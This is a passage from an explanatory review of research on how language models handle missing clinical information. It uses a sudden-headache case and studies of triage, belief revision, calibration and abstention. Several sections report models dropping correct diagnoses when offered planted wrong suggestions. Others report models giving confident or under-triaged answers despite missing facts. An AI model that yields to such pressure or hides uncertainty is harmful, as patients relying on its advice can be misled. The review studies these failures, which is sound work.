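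The test results suggest that training models to give complete replies isn't the whole explanation, because models often couldn't identify the missing facts even when that was their only task. But this evidence applies less directly to medicine. A logic puzzle may require a long chain of unfamiliar rules, while the headache case depends on one well-known link between sudden onset and haemorrhage, so a model could fail the puzzle and still ask the woman the right question. None of the four studies tested whether models could read an ordinary patient's message and identify the missing fact that would most change the advice. They also examined only what the models wrote, so a model may have some internal signal that a fact is missing which doesn't appear in its answer.

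NICE already has a usable list of warning signs that it asks clinicians to consider when a patient has a headache. A service could have a model mark each sign as present, absent or unknown, and have code choose the next question. After the woman's first message, the speed of onset would be unknown, so the code could ask about it even if the model hadn't thought of a haemorrhage. This approach is harder to use when someone writes only that she has been tired for months, because tiredness has so many causes that the model would first have to work out which list to use.

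## Whether models revise a first diagnosis as evidence arrives

After reading that her headache is probably tension-type, the woman might add, without being asked, that the pain reached its worst within seconds. If the chatbot then tells her to go to hospital, its early answer has done little harm, but if it keeps its first diagnosis, she may stay at home with a haemorrhage.

### How far a finding should move a diagnosis

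Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a new finding justifies. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is the share of people with the condition who have the finding, divided by the share of people without the condition who have it. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a haemorrhage was 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. Sudden onset accompanied 90% of haemorrhages and 10% of benign headaches, so its likelihood ratio was 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 199, or a 4.3% chance.

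A model is anchoring if it revises its estimate too little, for example by raising the chance of haemorrhage from 0.5% to only 1% after learning that the onset was sudden. That would treat sudden onset as having a likelihood ratio of about 2. A model can also revise too much, for example by jumping to 50%, which would require a likelihood ratio of 199. Or it may revise in response to information that doesn't bear on the diagnosis. If the woman writes that her sister thinks it's stress, and sisters say this equally often whether or not there is a haemorrhage, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance should stay at 0.5%.

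Some opinions do count as evidence. If a neurologist has examined the woman and suspects a haemorrhage, the likelihood ratio for that opinion is above 1. How far above depends on how accurate the neurologist is and whether the neurologist noticed anything that is missing from the model's input.

The rule also implies that the order of the findings shouldn't matter, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. But in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment, a misleading detail lowered medical students' accuracy more when it came at the beginning of a case than at the end.

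### Rating the effect of one new finding

Script concordance tests, which medical educators use to assess reasoning under uncertainty, come close to asking for a likelihood ratio. McCoy and colleagues turned them into a benchmark for language models, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It has 750 questions from ten datasets, according to PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* Each item presents a vignette, adds a piece of information, and asks how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. An item about the woman might read:

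- You are thinking of a subarachnoid haemorrhage.
- You then learn that the pain reached its worst within seconds.
- The haemorrhage is now: much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

These tests normally score each answer by how many members of a panel of experienced clinicians chose it, rather than against a single correct answer. If six of ten clinicians choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, an answer of +1 earns full credit, +2 earns half and 0 earns a sixth.

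Models often scored below senior residents, doctors in the later years of specialist training, and AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. ICT&health's *Study* reports that McCoy found advanced models overestimate the relevance of trivial details and fail to update when the patient's information changes. On the five-point scale, a model overrates a trivial detail if it chooses −2 or +2 when most experts are nearer the middle, and fails to update if it chooses 0 when the experts moved. Anchoring alone therefore can't describe the results, because models moved too far on some findings and not far enough on others.

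*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of the work, found that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, even though o1-preview reasons at length before answering and usually did better on other medical tests. Newer models have replaced both.

The scoring may explain some of the gap. If the experts on a panel seldom choose −2 or +2, a test-taker can gain credit by avoiding the ends of the scale, without judging the findings any better. The panel's answers are also opinions about likelihood ratios, and for many findings nobody has measured the true value.

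### When the message already contains the facts

A model can also misjudge findings that it receives all at once. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health feature that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in January 2026. This Mount Sinai study led to reports that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies.

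The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health gave 960 responses, one for each variant, choosing among four levels of care that ranged from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

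Three physicians classed four of the vignettes as clear emergencies. The model under-triaged these in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies separately.

| Responses that under-triaged an emergency | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
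| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% therefore comes from two illnesses, and mostly from asthma. It isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

According to the study's supplement, the prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The test therefore shows how the model weighed the facts it had, but can't show whether it would have asked for a missing one. In the asthma case, it weighed the facts badly. It described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you’re not ventilating well", then discounted this because he could still speak in full sentences.

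The ketoacidosis error was different because the diagnosis needed no revision, and the mistake was in deciding how urgently to act on it. In ketoacidosis, acids build up in the blood of a person with diabetes, and the condition needs emergency treatment even when it looks mild. In five responses, ChatGPT Health identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis but still recommended waiting. All five errors came in the version with blood tests, where the model described normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, although the same tests confirmed the emergency.

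Measurements usually helped, raising accuracy in the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because the model sent fewer people to a doctor unnecessarily when their results were normal. In non-urgent cases, this over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4%.

### A friend's reassurance

The comments from other people, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", added an opinion but didn't change the medical facts. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the comments' effect in edge cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of care. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment and 32 of 240 with one.

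Those counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio is higher, at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The comments clearly had an effect, but the interval is too wide to tell how large it was.

The consequences were milder than the odds ratio might suggest. Of the 32 shifts that occurred with a comment, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable. Only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and some comments were false alarms, not reassurance. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), though chance could explain the difference. A friend's reassurance seems to have changed close decisions without causing the missed emergencies.

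Irrelevant test results could also change whether ChatGPT showed a banner with a crisis line. When a 27-year-old man described suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal blood tests, even though normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often when the message included results, so the effect had no consistent direction. Software outside the model may also control the banner.

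### The reply and the retest

OpenAI welcomed the research but objected to the method. According to Digital Health Insights, its spokesperson said people are meant to use ChatGPT Health over several messages, adding context in response to follow-up questions. That is a fair reason not to treat the 52% as a real-world rate, but it doesn't explain why the model discounted a warning sign it had already identified.

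In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one variant of each original vignette. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They also had the cases rewritten as a patient might describe them, without changing the facts.

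| How the models received and answered the four emergency vignettes | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one-letter answer | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 21% |

The rise to 50% is less alarming than it looks because every prose answer that counted as under-triage had recommended care the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "go to the ER now", and the two language models used as judges chose the former. In addition, 60% of the prose answers told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report. A patient could act sensibly on such an answer even though it scored as a failure.

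In the retest, the models still failed in 8 of 48 responses (17%) with the original prompt. All 8 failures came from the asthma case without measurements, the same vignette that ChatGPT Health had handled worst. The 17% isn't directly comparable to the original 52%, which covers 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four variants that both studies used.

### Suggestions one at a time

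The next experiments begin after a model has chosen an answer, then offer it alternatives without adding any facts about the patient. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on two banks of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and on difficult published cases from *JAMA* journals. Fifteen were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A test ran like this:

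1. The model reads the full question and chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer.
2. If it chooses correctly, the researchers offer another wrong answer and ask whether it wants to stick or switch.
3. They repeat this until the model switches or they run out of wrong answers.

In a second version, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model should have chosen "None of the above" and stuck with it. The table shows results on MedQA.

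| | Correct with all options at once | Chose the correct answer and kept it | Chose "None of the above" and kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 70.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% |

A small risk of abandoning a correct answer compounds over several suggestions. A model that keeps a correct answer 90% of the time at each of four decisions will have it at the end only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). GPT-5.2 lost almost nothing this way on MedQA and only 2.3 to 2.5 points on the other two sets.

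The average loss on MedQA was 16.4 points, but it falls to about 7.6 without three Qwen3 models. Those three kept the correct answer about 6% of the time on MedQA, where they made four decisions, and 13% on the other sets, where they made three. Coin tosses would produce almost exactly the same rates, so these models were probably choosing at random, perhaps because of a problem with the format, rather than yielding to arguments.

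Models kept to "None of the above" less often than to a correct answer. Guo and colleagues put the average drop at 32.4 points on MedQA, but that figure is unreliable because the baseline they list for abstention is identical to ordinary accuracy for all 17 models. The final rates don't depend on the baseline. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" and kept to it in about half of the MedMCQA questions and *JAMA* cases, but chose and kept the correct answer in more than three-quarters.

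A model that never switched would do well on both versions, so the researchers also checked whether models could accept a correct suggestion. After a model rejected one wrong answer in favour of "None of the above", the researchers offered it either the correct answer or another wrong one. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of correct suggestions and 20.1% of wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted correct suggestions about as often (94.4%) but also accepted 53.0% of wrong ones.

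The paper calls this "blind switching" and says that most models tended towards it, but its averages support the weaker conclusion that most models could partly tell good suggestions from bad ones and still accepted far too many of the bad ones. On average, the 17 models accepted correct suggestions 66–71% of the time and wrong ones 36–48%, depending on the question set. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

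### A wrong diagnosis from a doctor or a neighbour

Choosing between exam options is easier for a model than defending a diagnosis it has produced itself. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ROUNDS*, using the 1,035 staged cases from MINT. Seven models received all the facts of each case, one piece at a time, and then named a diagnosis without answer options. The researchers then told the models that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a specific alternative, which was wrong, and asked them to reconsider. The models could decline to give a diagnosis before and after the suggestion.

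| | Correct diagnosis lost after clinicians' suggestion | Correct diagnosis lost after neighbours' suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 38.3% | 1.6% |
| Med42-70B | 39.4% | 2.3% |

These are shares of all cases, including those the model got wrong at first. For GPT-5-mini, the clinicians' suggestion turned 116 correct diagnoses into wrong ones and 43 into refusals to answer. About 88% of those wrong answers were the planted diagnosis. The four medical models were generally the most easily swayed by clinicians, though the study can't show that medical training caused this.

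Part of the difference between the effects of clinicians' and neighbours' suggestions came from how the researchers worded them. In a separate test that changed only the source of the suggestion, GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was 64.9% after the clinicians' suggestion and 71.8% after the neighbours'. The gap was about 7 points, compared with about 14 in the main experiment.

A planted diagnosis is always wrong, but the model isn't told that. Real clinicians are often right, so giving their opinion some weight is reasonable. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to one of two diagnoses, and five clinicians, each of whom would choose correctly 70% of the time, vote four to one for the other. If their judgements are independent, the vote multiplies the odds for the other diagnosis by about 12.7. The model's confidence in its first diagnosis should fall to 41%, so it should switch.

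Fang and colleagues also tested votes like this, with one to four of the five clinicians supporting the correct diagnosis. They gave GPT-5-mini the same earlier conversation each time, so that only the advice changed.

| Advice to GPT-5-mini | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the wrong diagnosis | 59.4% |
| Both diagnoses, no votes | 82.9% |
| One of five clinicians supports the correct diagnosis | 62.4% |
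| Two of five | 74.4% |
| Three of five | 83.2% |
| Four of five | 90.0% |

Mentioning the correct diagnosis without any votes raised accuracy a lot, presumably because recognising a diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. Adding that four of five clinicians opposed it removed most of the benefit. It makes sense that accuracy rose with the number of correct votes, but the study doesn't report how reliable the clinicians are, so we can't tell whether GPT-5-mini gave their votes too much weight.

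The accuracy figures are also approximate. GPT-5-mini judged whether the diagnoses were correct, and two resident physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted.

### New facts and new opinions

GPT-5-mini abandoned correct diagnoses less often in MINT's staged cases than in ROUNDS, perhaps because MINT gave models new facts after their first answer, while ROUNDS gave them only an opinion. As more facts arrived in MINT, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong in 1.7% of MedQA cases and corrected wrong answers far more often. In ROUNDS, it lost a correct diagnosis in 15.4% of cases when clinicians suggested a wrong one. Both tests used the same cases, but only MINT supplied answer options.

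The tests also push models in opposite directions, because the later facts in MINT mostly favour the right answer, while the planted diagnosis in ROUNDS is always wrong. A model that went along with whatever came last would therefore appear to revise well in MINT and badly in ROUNDS. To tell whether a model is weighing evidence or just going along, researchers would need to give the same model both helpful and misleading findings, and both correct and wrong suggestions.

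MINT contains some evidence that models anchor on a first answer. For example, Med42-70B's final accuracy was lower after an early guess. In MINT's laboratory experiment, Fang and colleagues found that when GPT-5-mini corrected itself, it usually did so soon after the error. With an early laboratory result, 77.8% of its corrections in lab-dependent diseases came one turn after the wrong answer. This is only weak evidence that errors become harder to correct over time, because the percentage probably represents seven of nine corrections.

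New facts don't always improve a diagnosis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models worked through cases in three rounds, and the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% after the first round to 41.6% after the third. Over those rounds, 111 of the 323 diagnoses that began wrong or only partly correct became fully correct, but 156 of the 307 that began fully correct did not stay so.

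Most of those 156 became partly correct rather than wrong. The later rounds added details such as molecular findings, and full credit required a diagnosis specific enough to reflect them. A model could therefore lose credit for not naming the exact type, even if it still had the right disease. The paper interprets its results as a sign that early errors are far harder to recover from, but much of the same pattern could appear if models failed to refine a correct diagnosis.

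Patients often mix facts and opinions. The woman might write, "My doctor said it was a migraine last time, but this one hit me in seconds." The sudden onset should raise the chatbot's estimate of the chance of a haemorrhage. The doctor's opinion concerns an earlier headache and is weak evidence about this one. If the doctor had seen her today, the chatbot could ask what the examination showed and whether the doctor knew how the pain began, then weigh those facts instead of deferring to the doctor's authority.

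## Confidence on incomplete cases

The chatbot may have assigned a high or low probability to tension-type headache when it told the woman that her symptoms sounded like one. Overconfidence would explain why it didn't ask about the onset only if that probability was higher than her message justified. To test this explanation, researchers have to measure a model's confidence and see whether it falls when they remove facts from a case.

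### Ways to read a model's confidence

The easiest way to find out how confident a model is in its diagnosis is to ask it for a percentage. It generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so a stated 80% may not match the probabilities it computed while producing the answer.

Researchers can sometimes read those probabilities directly. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it has to answer A, B, C or D, its confidence in A is the probability of that letter divided by the total probability of all four letters.

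*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) compared the confidence that models stated with their token probabilities on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, in which the correct option had been replaced with one for insufficient information. GPT-4o's two measures nearly agreed, at 86.3% stated and 88.3% from the tokens. Llama 3 (8B) stated 97.0%, but its token probability averaged 28.0%. An even spread over four options would give each 25%, so either Llama 3 was almost undecided while claiming near-certainty, or the researchers' method of extracting the probabilities didn't work well for it. OpenAI's interface doesn't supply token probabilities for GPT-5, so the researchers had only its stated percentages.

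A researcher can measure agreement across repeated samples without access to the model's internals, by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the model gives the same diagnosis. This requires ten replies instead of one, and the model can give the same wrong diagnosis every time.

The woman with the headache would have only the chatbot's tone to judge its confidence by. The chatbot could write "This sounds like" whether the probability of its diagnosis was 60% or 99%, and a company can change how tentative its chatbot sounds without changing how often it is right.

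### Expected calibration error

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal. Researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups that each span 10 percentage points. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

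calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Here are five invented cases.

| Case | Stated confidence | Diagnosis correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Yes |
| 2 | 94% | No |
| 3 | 93% | Yes |
| 4 | 68% | No |
| 5 | 62% | Yes |

The top three cases are in the 90–100% group. Their average confidence is 95%, but only two of the three answers are right (66.7%), a gap of 28.3 points. The other two cases are in the 60–70% group. Their average confidence is 65%, and one of the two answers is right (50%), a gap of 15 points.

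calibration error = 3/5 × 28.3 + 2/5 × 15 = 23 percentage points

If the model had stated 60% for every case, its calibration error would have been zero, because it got three of the five right. But its confidence would have been useless for deciding which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The five cases give an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, because the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the six possible pairs.

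### A thousand headache consultations

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that models don't become more cautious as a patient's history gets thinner. Their main evidence is a study of simulated headache consultations by Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. Auger and Scott produced and tested each transcript as follows:

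1. They picked one of 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses, gave the patient facts that met the official criteria for it, and filled in the other details at random.
2. A simulated doctor asked scripted questions. A language model answered as the patient, with a personality that might be terse, rambling, stoical or anxious.
3. The transcript covered 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the full history. At 20%, it covered only 8 of 40 clinical features. Every transcript ended by stating that the neurological examination was normal.
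4. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read the transcript and answered seven separate questions about the diagnosis, tests, drugs and follow-up. For each test, they could reply that it was inappropriate to decide from the current information.

| | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to decide about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
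| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies given routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

With four-fifths of the history missing, GPT-5.2 still gave a definite yes or no about tests 86% of the time. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models "maintained confidence even where incorrect". But none of the measures in the table measures confidence directly. Auger and Scott asked the models to put a percentage on each diagnosis, but the main paper doesn't report those percentages. The number of diagnoses listed is a poor substitute, because a model that lists five could give the first 95% or 30%, and the models may write about five whenever asked for a comprehensive list. The study therefore shows that sparse histories made the models' decisions only slightly more cautious, but not whether their confidence fell.

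The triage results are the most worrying, but the test offered only four levels of care and no option to request more information, so the only cautious answer was to recommend early care. Emergencies also made up 7 of the 33 diagnoses, a far higher share than among real headaches. Given few facts and a normal examination, a model that relied on real-world frequencies would often rate an emergency as unlikely, perhaps correctly. Recommending routine follow-up would still be dangerous if the missing facts included a sudden onset.

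There were few emergencies at each level of completeness. GPT-5.2's percentages are consistent with 3 unsafe recommendations out of 43 with full histories and 18 out of 42 with the thinnest, so the increase is clear but its size is uncertain. Far fewer patients support the abstract's claim that, with incomplete transcripts, both models discouraged 100% of lumbar punctures (tests of the fluid around the spine) in patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage. Across the cases where the test was due, GPT-5.2 advised against it in 12.5% and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%, which look like two and three patients out of 16. If those percentages cover all levels of completeness, the 100% describes at most two patients for GPT-5.2 and three for GPT-5-mini.

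### Questions without a right answer

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues reported a starker failure in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Metacognition here means a model's ability to judge its own knowledge. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, almost no model could recognise when missing information made a question unanswerable, and the models answered such questions with full confidence.

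Newer models do better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two models on the 1,373 questions in MetaMedQA, the benchmark behind the earlier finding. For each question, the models had to give an answer, a confidence percentage and a judgement on whether more information was needed.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
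| Calibration error | 27.6 points | 6.2 points |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognised that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised an unanswerable question | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 was still slightly overconfident. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the model failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions. The calibration error covers all the questions, so it could be small overall and much larger on the unanswerable ones.

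Tahermazandarani and colleagues found an even clearer separation between a model's confidence and its decision to answer. On the original 500 questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an accuracy of 82.8% and an average confidence of 80.9%. When they removed the correct option, its average confidence fell to 69.1%, but it chose "insufficient information" in only 19.2% of cases. GPT-4o chose that option about twice as often (38.2%), although its average confidence was higher, at 86.3%. GPT-5 stated a confidence of about 80% or less for about three-quarters of its unsupported answers, so it had apparently detected a problem but answered anyway.

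The cases were still complete, as in Handler and colleagues' altered exam questions, so "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true. The researchers also report that warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" hardly lowered the models' confidence, which they interpret as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But they added the warnings to complete questions, and accuracy barely changed, so GPT-5 had little reason to become less confident.

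### Conformal prediction and the option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, did remove facts, and they measured uncertainty by the number of answers a model left open. Their method, conformal prediction, turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers:

1. The researchers set aside some questions with known answers, and note the probability the model gives to the correct option in each.
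2. They find the cut-off that the correct option reaches in 90% of those questions. Suppose it is 15%.
3. For each new question, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%.

A set with one answer means that the model is confident, and a larger set means that it is less so. Suppose an exam question describes a woman whose headache reached its worst within seconds, and a researcher then deletes that detail. With invented probabilities:

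| | Haemorrhage | Migraine | Tension-type | Sinusitis | Answers in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset stated | 91% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 1 |
| Onset removed | 17% | 30% | 51% | 2% | 3 |

If new questions resemble the ones used to find the cut-off, the set will contain the correct answer at least about 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over many questions and doesn't apply to each patient. It may also fail for a patient's message, which doesn't look much like an exam question. The cut-off also doesn't account for harm. If the probability of haemorrhage in the second row were 10%, the set would exclude haemorrhage, even though a 10% chance would be ample reason for a scan.

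Machcha and colleagues tested models on two banks of exam questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini find and delete the details needed to answer each question, then tested the complete and incomplete versions with and without an option to abstain. Deleting the details generally enlarged the sets of answers less than adding the option did. Part of that difference may be automatic, because the option is itself an answer that can enter the set. Still, if the details were as important as intended, deleting them should have had a large effect.

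Human reviewers checked a sample of the incomplete questions. They rated the importance of the deleted details at 2.39 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, and judged abstaining to be right in 77.55% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a small sample of 49 questions, in which the reviewers judged abstaining to be right on 38 and the model abstained on seven, including five of those 38.

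Letting Qwen models reason at length before answering didn't help. Their sets of possible answers generally became slightly smaller, and they abstained slightly less often.

### The same patient with different facts

How far a model's confidence should fall when information is missing depends on how much harder the case has become. If the model can still diagnose a patient correctly without the examination findings, its confidence shouldn't fall much. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, therefore measured both accuracy and confidence. To measure accuracy, they showed a model different parts of the same patient's record, had it diagnose each version ten times, and counted the correct answers. To measure confidence, they separately asked it to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and recorded the probability it gave to answering. Ideally,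 that probability would match the share of correct answers.

One patient was a two-day-old boy who had green vomit and a swollen abdomen and had not passed stool. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggested a blockage, but only a biopsy could confirm the cause. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after the researchers trained its confidence.

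| Facts shown | Correct diagnoses in ten tries | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| All of these | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model was usually wrong when it had only the history, but it was almost as confident as it was with the biopsy. Li and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the results across all the medical cases are less extreme. Each time they added facts about a patient, they compared the change in confidence with the change in success. For four models on two sets of medical cases, the correlation before training was between 0.25 and 0.45, where 1 would mean that the two moved together perfectly. Confidence stated as a percentage generally followed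 the facts less closely.

The pilot study *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave a medical model cases that could be either Alzheimer-type dementia or cognitive problems caused by depression. The model's confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell when key information was missing. The task was deliberately narrow, with only two possible diagnoses. Together, the two studies suggest that confidence usually falls when facts are missing, but often by too little.

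A model's confidence may also depend on the amount of information it has instead of the content. Li and colleagues tested models on general-knowledge questions that require a chain of three facts, each in its own paragraph. Given only the first two facts, one model was 71% confident that it could answer before further training, but it succeeded only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence with the same two facts was 16%. A chatbot might similarly become more confident in a diagnosis when a patient writes three paragraphs about her stressful week, even if she doesn't say how her headache began.

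The training taught each model to match its confidence to its measured success rate on many versions of each case. On the medical cases, this raised the correlation to between 0.39 and 0.63. Training on complete cases alone worked less well, because a model could learn from them which cases were hard but not how a missing fact affects its accuracy.

### Overconfidence as a cause of early answers

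If overconfidence causes models to answer too early, their confidence should be too high when they stop asking questions. Correcting that confidence should then delay the answer, and the delay should improve it.

The evidence on the first point is mixed. Qwen3.5-9B was far too confident before it had seen the biopsy, while GPT-5 often answered with only moderate stated confidence. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a model failed on two of ten hard cases, both times by reaching a firm conclusion from too little evidence. It had stated a confidence of 0.7 with no laboratory results. If 70% was a fair estimate, the mistake was treating it as enough to answer. Lowering a model's confidence could hide that mistake without correcting the standard it uses to decide whether to answer.

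When a program compares the model's confidence with a threshold, as MediQ's confidence rule did, raising the threshold is an easy way to delay some answers, even if the confidence is badly calibrated. Scaling down every confidence figure has the same effect, because the cases stay in the same order. To improve the timing, a correction has to change which cases rank as most ready to answer.

Li and colleagues show that their training does this. They ranked versions of the MedQA cases by confidence and checked accuracy among the versions with the highest confidence.

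| Share of case versions answered | Correct, before training | Correct, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 10% | 93.7% | 99.1% |
| Most confident 30% | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| Most confident 50% | 65.4% | 74.0% |

Even the untrained confidence was useful, since accuracy rose when the model skipped the cases it was unsure of. Better confidence improved accuracy further at each answer rate. But a chatbot couldn't skip those cases and would have to continue the interview. The researchers prepared each version of the cases in advance and acknowledge that they didn't test live conversations.

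MediQ did test live conversations, and its confidence rule improved accuracy, though partly by producing better questions. None of these studies isolated the effect of overconfidence, which would require running the same interviews with corrected and uncorrected confidence and the same method of choosing questions. Waiting to diagnose also helps only if the model then obtains the right fact. For the baby with Hirschsprung disease, adding the examination or the X-ray to the history raised accuracy only from 20% to 40%, while adding the biopsy to the X-ray raised it to 100%.

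### Good calibration and early stopping

Removing overconfidence might not be enough to make a model wait. Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error of a model's confidence has two parts. One measures whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average across all versions of a case. The other measures whether its confidence rises and falls with its chance of success as the facts change.

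The five rows for the baby show the difference. The model's average success rate across them was 60%, so we can compare its confidence with that of a hypothetical model whose confidence is always 60%.

| | Error in the average | Error in following the facts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.255 |
| Always 60% | 0.000 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| After training | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

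Always reporting 60% confidence removes the overconfidence and more than halves the total error. But the imaginary model would report the same confidence from the history alone as with the biopsy, so no threshold could make it wait for the biopsy and then answer.

A model can also estimate the probability of a diagnosis accurately and still ask too few questions. In the earlier example, a model that was correctly 99.5% sure of a benign headache should still have asked about the onset. Its calibration error would be zero, but if it answered every such message without asking, its only errors would be missed haemorrhages.

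Sivanathan and colleagues argue that triage should depend on confidence that dangerous alternatives "have been sufficiently excluded" rather than confidence in the most likely diagnosis. This fits the headache consultations better than overconfidence alone does, because the models sometimes listed a haemorrhage and still advised against the test that could find it. But excluding every danger would bring back endless questions and unnecessary scans, and Sivanathan and colleagues also want evaluations to penalise models that refer everyone.

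A separate check on the missing facts can catch cases that a confidence threshold would let through. The program in *Grading the Graders* applied the determinacy test to the Alvarado score for appendicitis. It flagged one of the overconfident diagnoses because the patient's score could be anywhere from 3 to 8, but accepted a high-risk classification for another patient, whose score would be 7 to 9 whatever the missing blood count showed. The program's decisions didn't depend on how confident the model was, though the experiment was tiny.

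## Training for a complete single reply as the cause

GPT-5 answered altered exam questions while stating only moderate confidence, so overconfidence doesn't explain its answers well. It may have answered because developers have trained chat models to give a complete answer rather than ask a question.

### How training could discourage questions

Developers train a chat model in stages, and several of them could teach it to answer.

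1. The developer trains a base model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. It learns to continue text, but not yet to act as an assistant.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example conversations. If nearly every question in the examples gets a full answer, the model learns to give one.
3. In preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer then makes replies like the chosen ones more likely. Some developers first train a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices and scores new replies.
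4. The developer tests versions of the model on benchmarks and has a reason to prefer those that score well.

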